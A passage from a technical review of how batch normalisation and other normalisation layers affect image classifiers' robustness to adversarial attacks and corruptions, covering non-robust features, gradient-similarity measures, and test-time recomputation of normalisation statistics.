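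Lower clean accuracy accounts for little of the drop in robust accuracy, although a network that misclassifies a clean image cannot be robustly right about it. Under attack, the ResNet-50 without normalisation kept 39% of its clean accuracy, while the version with instance normalisation kept 20%. Benz and colleagues suspect that instance normalisation does extra harm because it removes information about style, such as colour, which an attacker can alter only with large changes to the pixels.

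Layer, instance and group normalisation lowered robust accuracy about as much as BN, although they have no running statistics. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* attributes BN's vulnerability to running statistics that become inaccurate on adversarial images. This inaccuracy may add to the problem in BN, but it cannot be the general cause, because the other layers lose robustness without it.

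### Noise, fog and contrast

BN's effect is less consistent on common corruptions than on attacks. Galloway and colleagues tested three pairs of networks on all 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, including the four extra ones. BN raised the average raw error (without dividing by AlexNet's) by only about two points, and most of that increase came from noise. The network with BN made more errors on all four kinds of noise, in every pair and at every severity. For the 13-layer VGG, accuracy under Gaussian noise was 43.6% with BN and 64.5% without. On many of the other corruptions, the difference was within random error.

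Benz and colleagues found that VGG-16 networks without batch normalisation (BN) did better on noise, while those with it did better on fog and reduced contrast. Adversarially trained networks likewise do better than ordinary ones on noise and worse on fog and reduced contrast. Benz and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the network without BN relies less on non-robust features.

The reversal is less settled than the result for noise. In Galloway's experiments, BN lowered the eight-layer VGG's accuracy on contrast by 4.4 points but raised the wide ResNet's by 4.9. Galloway and colleagues suggest that accuracy on contrast, snow and spatter follows clean accuracy, which was highest in the wide ResNet. They argue that these corruptions leave texture visible, whereas noise destroys it and leaves mainly shapes and edges, so the noise results may mean that BN makes a network rely more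 on texture. Instance normalisation did especially well on contrast in Benz's test, perhaps simply because dividing by the image's own standard deviation cancels much of a uniform loss of contrast.

### Attack strength and budget

Neither group used AutoAttack, and Galloway and colleagues state that they did not intend a formal security evaluation. PGD may fail more often against networks without BN, which would exaggerate the gap. Results from Benz and colleagues show that this can happen. They repeated PGD with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which depends on the gap between class scores. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, measured accuracy fell from 29.2% to 17.1% without BN and from 9.2% to 8.7% with it, cutting the difference from 20 percentage points to 8. For VGG-16, the same change widened the difference from 5 points to 10, and on ImageNet it had little effect. Accuracy under attack was lower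 with BN in every case, but the size of the difference for any one network depends on the attack.

A weak enough attack reverses the ordering, so that the network with BN is more accurate. Under single-step FGSM with a budget of 4/255, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 kept 51.3% accuracy with BN and 23.3% without. Benz and colleagues explain that the loss of a network with BN curves more sharply around each image, so one long step in a straight line tends to miss. PGD recomputes its direction at every step and does not depend on the loss being linear. Their FGSM test also used a larger budget than their PGD tests, so the tests differ in more than the number of steps. The choice of attack matters even more in hybrid adversarial training, where Zhang and colleagues measured 29.9% robust accuracy for a ResNet with BN under ten-step PGD and 0.5% under AutoAttack.

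Galloway and colleagues checked whether PGD had failed on the networks without BN. They made adversarial images on one VGG network and tested them on others, so the attack did not use the target's gradients. Images made with BN and tested without it left accuracy 10 to 16 points higher than images made without BN and tested with it. They concluded that the networks without BN were more robust. But this comparison changes both the network that makes the images and the target. When the images came from an 11-layer network without BN, the 13-layer target with BN was more accurate than the one without, at 42.9% against 37.8%. When they came from a network with BN, the target with BN was less accurate, at 45.0% against 58.2%. In both cases the images reduced accuracy more when the source and target either both had BN or both lacked it, so the check does not settle whether the networks without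 BN were more robust.

The budgets are also very small. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.25, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by about a sixth of 1/255. Galloway's $\ell_\infty$ budgets are roughly 4/255 on SVHN, 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and less than 1/255 on ImageNet. When Benz and colleagues allowed a full 1/255 on ImageNet, ResNet-50 kept 2.2% accuracy without BN and 0.5% with it. At the more usual budget of 8/255, both kinds of network have practically no accuracy left. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 and a variant without BN, which standardises the weights instead of the activations, on clean ImageNet images. PGD reduced the accuracy of both to practically zero. Removing BN makes accuracy fall more slowly as the budget grows from zero, but it does not make a network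 withstand a normal attack.

### Differences in training

Benz and colleagues changed only the normalisation layer and kept the training settings the same, but the same settings can act differently on the two networks. Without BN, weight decay limits how steeply the network responds to its input. It cannot do this through a convolution that feeds a BN layer, because BN cancels any change in the size of the weights before it. Shrinking those weights instead makes each gradient step proportionally larger, which acts like a higher learning rate. This difference could explain part of the measured gap, but not all of it, since the MNIST network did 45 points worse with BN even when trained without weight decay.

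Swapping one normalisation layer for another may reduce accuracy mainly because the other settings don't suit the new layer. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) compares ResNet-18 variants on a version of CIFAR-10 with a misleading colour cue, keeping the other settings fixed. The variant with group normalisation reached 50.5% clean accuracy, against 69.8% with no normalisation. This was a single run on an artificial dataset. By contrast, when Wu and He trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, group normalisation came within a percentage point of BN.

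How vulnerable a normalised network is to attack also depends partly on how the optimiser treats its normalisation layers. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and it gives some robustness to small attacks without adversarial training. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) finds that SAM keeps this benefit if it perturbs only the normalisation layers.

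BN also speeds up training, so a network with BN has usually progressed further after the same number of passes through the data. A fairer design would compare networks at the same stage. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, did this when studying how much networks memorise wrongly labelled images. They compared saved versions of each network at matched amounts of training, matched test loss and matched accuracy, and BN increased memorisation in all three comparisons. They attribute this to the ratio $\gamma/\sigma$, in effect the gain of a channel, which exceeded 1 across a wide range of trained networks. The same matching would strengthen the robustness experiments. Of these, the MNIST experiment currently comes closest to a matched comparison, because its networks have nearly equal clean accuracies.

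### Replications and newer architectures

A later experiment agrees with the main finding. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that removing BN layers made networks more robust to attack but noticeably less accurate on the test set. It proposes keeping BN and reducing $\gamma$ to cap its gain, because limiting how much the convolutions can amplify a change achieves little if the BN layers can amplify it again.

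Comparisons between modern architectures are harder to interpret, because the architectures differ in much more than the normalisation layer. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) found that convolutional networks were as robust as transformers to adversarial attacks when trained with the transformers' recipe. An uncontrolled difference in training recipe could therefore be mistaken for an effect of BN or layer normalisation. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, list fewer normalisation layers among the changes that made convolutional networks more robust to unfamiliar kinds of image. They group this change with using fewer activation functions, so it is unclear how much normalisation contributed. In *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a ResNet with group normalisation had an error rate on ImageNet-C about 9 points lower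 than a ResNet-50 with BN, but the two networks use different versions of the ResNet design.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces layer normalisation with the error function, a fixed S-shaped function, applied to a scaled and shifted activation. The resulting models outperform those with layer normalisation on image recognition and several other tasks. Comparing the two kinds of model under AutoAttack would be a cleaner test of whether layer normalisation reduces robustness, because removing it does not lower accuracy in this architecture.

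### Training on adversarial images only

The losses described so far all occurred in networks trained on clean images. When Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on adversarial CIFAR-10 images, BN had no visible effect on robust accuracy. They report the same result for the other normalisation layers and on ImageNet.

The training objective suggests why. In the earlier two-channel example, the attack makes channel B indicate the wrong class. Relying on channel B therefore raises the loss when the network trains on attacked images, and gradient descent reduces the channel's influence however large the gain. Benz and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of non-robust features.

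This result does not hold for hybrid training. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that removing clean images from the training data was the most effective way to make networks with batch normalisation more robust.

The finding is also less precise than those for standard training. Benz and colleagues measured robust accuracy in this experiment with ten-step PGD on 1,000 test images, which gives each figure a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so a difference of two or three points could go unnoticed. The experiment does rule out a gap as large as the 20 points measured with PGD for ResNet-50 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images.

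## Tests of whether batch normalisation favours non-robust features

Benz and colleagues claim that BN increases the share of non-robust features among the features a network learns to use, not just the total number of useful ones. The lower robust accuracy of networks with BN fits this claim but cannot establish it, since a network can also lose robust accuracy by learning less.

They therefore separate three quantities. The *usefulness* of a network's features is the network's clean accuracy, and the features' *robust usefulness* is its robust accuracy. The features' *robustness* is, informally, the ratio of robust to non-robust features. Nobody can count the features in a deep network, so measuring this ratio requires a proxy.

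### Local input gradient similarity

The proxy is local input gradient similarity (LIGS). It compares the loss gradient at an image $x$ with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy, $x+\nu$:

$$\mathrm{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2\;\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\nu,y)\rVert_2}\right].$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. By default, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A high LIGS means the loss is close to linear around the image, so the direction of steepest increase hardly changes from one point to the next.

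Benz and colleagues had two reasons to expect local linearity to track robustness. Earlier work had derived a link between the two from a quadratic approximation of the loss around each image. Other researchers had penalised non-linearity during training and gained about as much robustness as adversarial training gives. Benz and colleagues then added LIGS to the training objective. Raising it made robust accuracy much higher and changed clean accuracy little.

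In a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, LIGS fell during training and was lower with BN than without throughout. It was also lower with BN when uniform noise, FGSM perturbations or PGD perturbations replaced the Gaussian noise. Instance, layer and group normalisation also lowered LIGS, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under adversarial training, LIGS stayed close to 1 and BN made almost no difference. Of the design choices studied, only normalisation changed LIGS substantially, while network width, depth, activation function, weight decay, learning rate and optimiser had little effect.

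LIGS measures how straight the loss is around an image, not how close the image lies to the decision boundary, so a classifier that relies entirely on a fragile feature can get a perfect score. One example is a linear classifier that takes the activations in the two-channel illustration from the discussion of theory as its input and uses only channel B. Its loss gradient for a given label always points in the same direction, so its LIGS is exactly 1, but a change of just over 0.01 in channel B is enough to change its prediction.

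An older hypothesis held that local linearity causes adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues reject it as a full explanation, partly because less linear classifiers are no more robust. This is consistent with Benz's results, in which the more linear networks were the robust ones, but it shows that linearity alone is weak evidence of robustness. The case for LIGS as a measure of feature robustness depends on whether it gives correct results for networks whose features are known, so Benz and colleagues needed datasets with known features.

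### How to build a dataset from chosen features

Ilyas and colleagues had devised the method. Their robust dataset aims to keep only the features that an adversarially trained classifier uses:

1. Train a classifier adversarially. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of its last layer before the class scores.
2. Take a training image $x$ with its label, for example a cat, and record $g(x)$.
3. Pick a different training image at random, whatever its class.
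4. Adjust the pixels of this second image by gradient descent until its activations come as close as possible to $g(x)$.
5. Store the adjusted image with the label "cat", and repeat for the whole training set.

In the stored image, the features that the robust classifier uses indicate a cat. All other features come from the random starting image, so on average they carry no information about the label. This assumes that the adjustment does not change those features, which nobody can check directly.

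A network trained normally on this dataset was far more robust than one trained on the original images. Under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.25, it classified 48.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 4.5% for the network trained on the original images. Its accuracy on unmodified test images was lower, at 85.4% compared with 95.3%.

The non-robust dataset is built using a classifier trained on clean images. Each training image is assigned a random class, perturbed within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 until the classifier predicts that class, and stored with that class as its label. A person might see a cat labelled "ship". The perturbation is too small to remove the cat's robust features, but they do not predict the label because it was chosen at random. A network can therefore learn the label only from patterns that a small perturbation can insert. Ilyas and colleagues trained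 a network on such images, and it reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

In another version, the new label is always the next class in the list, so robust features consistently point to the wrong class. Accuracy on ordinary images was still 43.7%.

Benz and colleagues combined the two methods to make a dataset of conflicting features. They perturbed images from the robust dataset towards the preceding class. In CIFAR-10 the class before "cat" is "bird", which gives the example in the last row of the table.

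| Dataset | Starting image | Change to the image | Stored label | Robust features indicate | Non-robust features indicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Random training image | Large, to match a cat's activations in a robust classifier | Cat | Cat | Nothing consistent |
| Non-robust | Cat | Small, towards a random class such as ship | Ship | Cat, which is unrelated to the label | Ship |
| Conflicting | Cat from the robust dataset | Small, towards bird | Bird | Cat | Bird |

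A test on ordinary images shows which features a network has learned from the conflicting dataset. During training, the robust features of a cat always came with the label "bird". A network that learned from the robust features will classify an ordinary cat as a bird, while one that learned from the non-robust features will classify it as a cat.

### What networks learn from these datasets

Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset with and without BN. LIGS stayed above 0.9 on the robust dataset and ended very low on the non-robust one, which supports its use as a proxy. On a dataset with both kinds of feature, made by the matching method but with a classifier trained on clean images, LIGS fell in between.

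On the non-robust dataset, the network without BN stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance level. The network with BN also stayed at chance for about 25 epochs (passes through the data) before its accuracy began to rise. LIGS climbed during this delay and dropped sharply once learning began. The delay recurred with different random seeds. Benz and colleagues interpret it as a warm-up in which the network learns features that are robust but hardly useful. This interpretation points to a weakness of LIGS, since a network can score highly while classifying no better than chance.

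The conflicting dataset gave the most informative result. With BN, the network first learned the robust features and then lost much of what it had learned. Accuracy measured by those features peaked near 80% within a few epochs and then fell steeply, while accuracy measured by the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without BN, the network used only the robust features throughout training. Building the dataset from ordinary images instead of the robust ones gave similar results.

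This order of learning agrees with the decline of LIGS during ordinary training. Benz and colleagues also connect it with earlier evidence that networks learn coarse image patterns before fine ones, since researchers commonly regard non-robust features as fine detail. If BN speeds up training, a network with BN should reach the non-robust stage sooner, but it is unclear whether a network without BN would also reach it, given enough time.

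### Slow learning and failed learning

The failure without BN on the non-robust dataset may reflect poor training settings. Benz and colleagues used the same settings with and without BN, including a learning rate of 0.01 that fell tenfold after 50 epochs and again after 100. The initial rate and batch size match those Ilyas and colleagues chose after trying several combinations on ResNet-50, a network that normally contains BN. The network with BN began to learn after about 25 epochs, well before the first cut. A network that needed 60 epochs to begin learning would by then have had only a tenth of the initial learning rate.

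The non-robust dataset also contains some signal from robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, took ten linear features from a robust model and proved that they withstand small perturbations. A linear classifier trained on the non-robust dataset using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Robust features can leak in because the labels are random, so each feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, and an attack that nudges it slightly towards the new class creates a small correlation. Trained on the version with a fixed shift of labels, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, and he found no sign of leakage. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the criticism and replied that they had built the fixed-shift version partly to rule out such leakage.

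Leakage weakens Benz's experiment. If their non-robust dataset leaks as much as Goh's copy, a network without BN could have beaten chance by using robust features alone. Its accuracy stayed at 10%, so it learned neither the robust features nor the non-robust ones. That looks more like a general failure to train on a difficult dataset than a specific inability to learn non-robust features. The comparison is imperfect, because Goh gave his classifier ready-made features and a deep network has to learn its own.

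This objection applies less to the conflicting dataset, where the network without BN did learn, and learned robust features. It could still have been stuck at a stage that the network with BN passed through in a few epochs. But slow learning and a preference for robust features are compatible explanations. The two-channel illustration showed that plain gradient descent is slow to use a faint channel unless BN rescales it. If non-robust features tend to be faint, a network without BN will learn them late or not at all within a normal training run. Benz and colleagues themselves say that why BN favours non-robust features and how it helps optimisation are essentially the same problem.

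They also tested whether other things that make training easier have the same effect. First, they replaced BN with Fixup, which sets the initial weights in a way designed to let ResNets train without normalisation. In networks of 20 and 56 layers, Fixup and BN gave almost the same clean accuracy, but LIGS was lower with BN. They then removed the skip connections, which also stabilise training. In the 56-layer network, this changed LIGS considerably early in training but only marginally by the end. So successful training alone does not lower LIGS as much as BN does.

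The Fixup result is the best evidence against the objection that networks without BN are simply undertrained, but it depends on LIGS as a proxy. A direct test would be to train a Fixup network on the non-robust dataset. If its accuracy were above chance, BN would not be necessary for learning non-robust features.

Benz and colleagues call BN "crucial for learning NRFs" (non-robust features), which is probably too strong. Their own CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 without BN lost more than two thirds of its accuracy under a very small attack, so by their account of adversarial examples it must also rely on many NRFs. The evidence fits the claim that BN increases reliance on NRFs better than the claim that networks need BN to learn them.

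### Transfer between networks

Adversarial images made for one network, the source, often fool others, and how often they do so may show what kind of features the attack altered. Benz and colleagues made adversarial images on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a basic iterative attack and tested them on six standard networks, including ResNet-50 itself. The average success rate was 74.2% when the source had BN and 90.3% when it did not. Over the other five networks, the averages were 69.1% with BN and 88.7% without, and the largest difference was on Inception-v3, from 34.2% to 72.1%. A VGG-19 source and two CIFAR-10 sources showed the same pattern.

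Benz and colleagues argue that an attack on robust features transfers well because many networks share those features. Attacks from adversarially trained sources, which should rely most on robust features, transferred even better, averaging 95.2% and 97.5% over the six targets. Benz and colleagues also saved a ResNet-18 at different points in training and used each copy as the source. Transfer improved sharply in the early epochs and then declined gradually, as would be expected if a network learned robust features first and non-robust ones later.

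They also extracted features from VGG-16 networks by the matching method used for the robust dataset, with each network in turn as the source, and measured how accurate the other types of network were with these features. The table gives the accuracies in per cent for sources with and without BN on their three shared targets.

| Source | Instance normalisation | Layer normalisation | Group normalisation |
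|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, without BN | 66.1 | 79.4 | 73.3 |
| Clean training, with BN | 50.4 | 59.4 | 54.4 |
| Adversarial training, without BN | 75.8 | 82.9 | 80.7 |
| Adversarial training, with BN | 78.8 | 84.5 | 83.7 |

After clean training, features from the network without BN were more useful to the other networks, by 16 to 20 points. After adversarial training the gap disappeared, and the network with BN came out slightly ahead. LIGS differed between the two kinds of training in the same way. Part of the gap after clean training may exist because a more sensitive network needs smaller pixel changes to match a given set of activations, which leaves less in the image for another network to recognise. But that sensitivity is close to what Benz and colleagues mean by reliance on non-robust features.

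The transfer of attacks is harder to interpret, because Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to shared *non-robust* features. They trained five architectures on the fixed-shift dataset built from a ResNet-50, and those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial images from ResNet-50. On their account, poor transfer from a source with BN would suggest that its adversarial images contain fewer features that other networks use. Both this account and Benz's claim can be right if the non-robust features that BN encourages are specific to individual networks. In that case, the transfer rate does not measure the ratio of robust to non-robust features, and the result supports Benz's claim only indirectly.

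### Retuning only the normalisation layers

Another kind of experiment is to freeze a trained network's filters and retrain only its BN layers. The filters determine which features are available, while BN's scale and offset determine how strongly each channel affects the layers after it. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) trained a ResNet-20 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then retrained its BN layers on adversarial ones. The scales and offsets make up 0.15% of the network's parameters. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 on 1,000 test images.

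| What adversarial training changed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training only) | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Running statistics | 93.6 | 0.1 |
| Scale and offset | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| Running statistics, scale and offset | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| Whole network, from scratch | 82.3 | 41.6 |
| BN layers only, with random filters | 56.7 | 2.0 |

Retuning the statistics, scale and offset together gave the network about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, but greatly reduced its clean accuracy. A network trained on clean images therefore contains some features that can support robust classification, even though it normally has no robustness at this budget. Random filters do not provide such features. When only its BN layers were trained, a network with random filters classified more than half the clean images correctly but almost none under attack.

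Walter and colleagues trace the difference to the channel gains, which fell by 0.177 on average after adversarial retuning. They conclude that the BN layers became more robust by switching off some of the fragile features. This supports the idea that a network's reliance on fragile features depends partly on its gains. It also shows that BN does not always favour such features, because the same parameters can suppress them when the training objective penalises them.

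New statistics from adversarial images gave no robustness on their own. This counts against the explanation in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, which attributes adversarial vulnerability to inaccurate running statistics. Retuning the scale and offset without updating the statistics also did poorly, probably because each change of scale alters the input to later layers, whose stored statistics then no longer match it.

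*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* reports two experiments on retuning the BN layers of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. A network trained only on adversarial images classified 62.3% of clean images correctly. Retuning its BN layers on clean images for a few epochs raised this to 73%, compared with 78.9% for a network trained normally. A network with filters trained on clean images had 0% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack, even after its BN layers were retuned on adversarial images.

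That zero seems to conflict with the 29.5% that Walter and colleagues measured. The ImageNet test was harder for the network because it had 1,000 classes instead of ten and a budget of 16/255 instead of 8/255, but easier because the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class, chosen at random. Together, the results suggest that clean training produces a limited set of robust features, enough for ten classes and a moderate attack but not for the ImageNet test.

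After training on adversarial images alone, the running statistics describe adversarial images. Correcting them for clean images may account for part of the gain of almost 11 points from clean retuning, so the gain may not come entirely from BN restoring useful non-robust features.

### Doubts about non-robust features

All these interpretations depend on adversarial examples working by changing non-robust features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not work this way. An ordinary targeted attack lowers one network's loss for a chosen wrong class. Nakkiran's attack also lowers the average loss of ten other networks for the *correct* class, so it searches for changes that fool only the network under attack. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it succeeded against that network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its images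 produced the same wrong class in a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with these images. A network trained on them classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on PGD images. The perturbations contained nothing for a network to learn. Ilyas and colleagues, who had already allowed for other causes, replied that the result strengthens the link between transfer and non-robust features.

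If adversarial images made on a network with BN transfer poorly to other networks, the network with BN may have more flaws of its own rather than more non-robust features. The experiment on conflicting features is stronger evidence on this point than the transfer results, because flaws peculiar to one network could not teach another network to classify ordinary test images.

Nakkiran also describes a toy problem in which robustness declines during training although the data contain no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A linear classifier can solve the problem and withstand very large perturbations. A ResNet-18 was robust after one epoch, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, a tiny perturbation changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network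 had distorted its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. Doan and colleagues found that BN increases memorisation of wrong labels, so this process could explain part of BN's effect on robustness. A fall in LIGS during training is consistent with both this process and a shift towards non-robust features.

His remaining objection is that, under the formal definition, every dataset has non-robust features, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. If so, a ratio of robust to non-robust features has no definite value, and Benz's claim makes sense only as a statement about behaviour, such as which of two conflicting cues a network follows.

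Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each in four ways, one supervised and three self-supervised. The self-supervised networks learned without labels, either by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after training on the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial images also transferred well between architectures under supervised training, but poorly between different kinds of training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts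 that suit one kind of training.

This finding does not contradict Benz's main claim, because every network in Benz's experiments learned from labels, but it changes what the claim means. If BN helps a network learn shortcuts that work only for supervised classification, part of its gain in clean accuracy may not reflect a better representation of the images. Li and colleagues did not compare networks with and without BN, so they did not test whether BN has the same effect in self-supervised training.

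They also challenge the robust dataset. A network trained normally on their version kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and a typical figure for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 was 12.4%. Self-supervised training on robust datasets gave almost no robustness. The features in these datasets are therefore only relatively robust. This is enough for the conflicting-features experiment, which requires only that one cue be much harder to reverse than the other. A network trained on the original images keeps almost no accuracy under an attack with a budget of 0.5, so the two cues do differ in robustness, though by less than the labels "robust" and "non-robust" suggest.

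## Recomputing the statistics on corrupted images

Corrupted images cause a separate problem from adversarial ones, because the running statistics no longer match the activations. Engineers can correct this mismatch by recomputing the means and variances on unlabelled test images while leaving the weights unchanged. This is called test-time BN adaptation.

### Origin in domain adaptation

The idea comes from domain adaptation, the field of adjusting a model trained on one kind of data (the source) to another kind (the target), usually without labels for the target. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed a version called adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. They hypothesised that a network's weights contain what it has learned about the classes, while its BN statistics contain what is particular to one type of image.

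A pilot experiment motivated this hypothesis. Li and colleagues gave an Inception network trained on ImageNet pictures of the same classes from two sources, the Caltech-256 collection and Bing image search. For each batch of 64 pictures, they recorded the means and variances in one layer. A linear classifier using only these numbers could identify the source of a batch almost perfectly. The two sources formed separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers, so adjusting the output layer alone would not be enough. The experiment shows that the statistics carry information about the source of the images, but it does not rule out that the weights do too.

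AdaBN improved accuracy only slightly on Office-31, a standard benchmark with pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Average accuracy across the six pairings of different training and test sources rose from 75.5% to 76.7%. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 74.2% when the network was trained on Amazon pictures and tested on webcam pictures, but fell from 57.9% to 57.4% in the opposite direction. AdaBN helps much more on corruption benchmarks, probably because one type of corruption changes every image in a similar way.

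### The procedure

For a set of test images that share a corruption, the basic version works as follows:

1. Keep all the learned weights fixed, including the scale and offset of each BN layer.
2. Pass the unlabelled images through the network together.
3. At each BN layer, compute every channel's mean and variance over these images, normalise with them, and pass the result to the next layer.
4. Read off the predictions, or store the new statistics and use them for later images.

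The statistics have to be recomputed one layer at a time, in order, because new statistics in one layer change the activations that reach the next. In common software, switching only the BN layers to training mode does this in a single pass. Schneider and colleagues warn users to shuffle the test images first. If the images are sorted by class, a batch may contain a single class, and its statistics will reflect that class as well as the corruption.

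A device that receives one image at a time can keep a running average of the statistics over the test images it has seen so far. Schneider and colleagues report that this works nearly as well as adapting to the whole test set at once.

### Mixing stored and new statistics

A small batch gives poor estimates of the mean and variance. Schneider and colleagues therefore combine them with the stored values. Let $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ be the running statistics from training, and let $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t^2$ be the statistics of a batch of $n$ test images. The layer gives the batch statistics a weight of $w = n/(N+n)$ and normalises with

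$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\hat\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\hat\sigma_t^2 .$$

The number $N$ is a pseudo-sample size that gives the stored statistics the same weight as $N$ test images. Setting $N=0$ discards the stored statistics, and a very large $N$ restores the ordinary test-time behaviour.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0 and variance of 1, and a batch of 32 corrupted images has a mean of 2 and variance of 4. With $N=16$, the stored values get a weight of one third and the batch values get two thirds, so the mixed mean is 1.33 and the mixed variance is $1/3 + 8/3 = 3.0$.

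| Statistics used | Mean | Variance | Mean of test activations after normalisation | Variance after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixed, $N=16$ | 1.33 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| Test batch only | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The mixed variance is not the variance of a pool made up of 16 training images and 32 test images. Such a pool would also vary because its two parts have different means, which adds

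$$w\,(1-w)\,(\hat\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 = \frac23\cdot\frac13\cdot 4 \approx 0.89$$

and gives 3.89 in total. Leaving this term out is reasonable, because the aim is to estimate the variance of the test images and not to describe a mixture. If a corruption moved the mean to 2 but left the variance at 1, the formula would correctly return 1, while the pooled variance would be 1.89.

### How much weight the stored statistics should get

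Stored statistics are precise but describe the wrong images, and batch statistics describe the right images but are noisy. Schneider and colleagues analyse this trade-off with a simple model of one channel whose activations follow a Gaussian distribution. They measure the error in the statistics with the squared Wasserstein distance, which for two Gaussians is

$$W_2^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 .$$

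The quantity of interest is the average distance between the mixed statistics and the true test statistics, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$, over random batches of $n$ images. It has no simple closed form, because the mixed standard deviation is the square root of a random quantity. Schneider and colleagues prove that it lies between two bounds. In terms of the weight $w$, the lower one is

$$L = \left(\sigma_t - \sqrt{(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)\sigma_t^2}\right)^2 + (1-w)^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 + \frac{w^2}{n}\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

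The first term is the error in the standard deviation. The second is the bias from the stored mean, and it grows with $N$. The last is the sampling noise in the batch mean, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The upper bound also includes an allowance for noise in the batch variance. Both bounds approach zero as the batch becomes very large.

A short calculation shows what this implies for $N$. If one ignores the error in the standard deviation and minimises the other two terms, the best value is

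$$N^* = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2} .$$

In the example this is $4/4 = 1$, so the 32 test images should replace the stored statistics almost entirely. Consistent with this, the full lower bound $L$ is about 0.12 at $N=1$ and 0.59 at $N=16$. For a milder corruption that moves the mean by 0.2 and leaves the variance at 1, $N^*$ is 25. An engineer doesn't know the size of the shift in advance, so has to choose a compromise value of $N$. Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available.

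They also measured the trade-off directly on ImageNet-C. The table gives the mCE of a ResNet-50, which scores 76.7 without adaptation.

| Test images, $n$ | $N=1$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ | $N=32$ | $N=64$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 72.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
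| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.9 |

The stored statistics matter most when there are few images. With a single image and $N=1$, the network makes more errors than AlexNet, but raising $N$ to 16 makes it more than 5 points better than with no adaptation. With 128 or more images, the choice of $N$ hardly matters.

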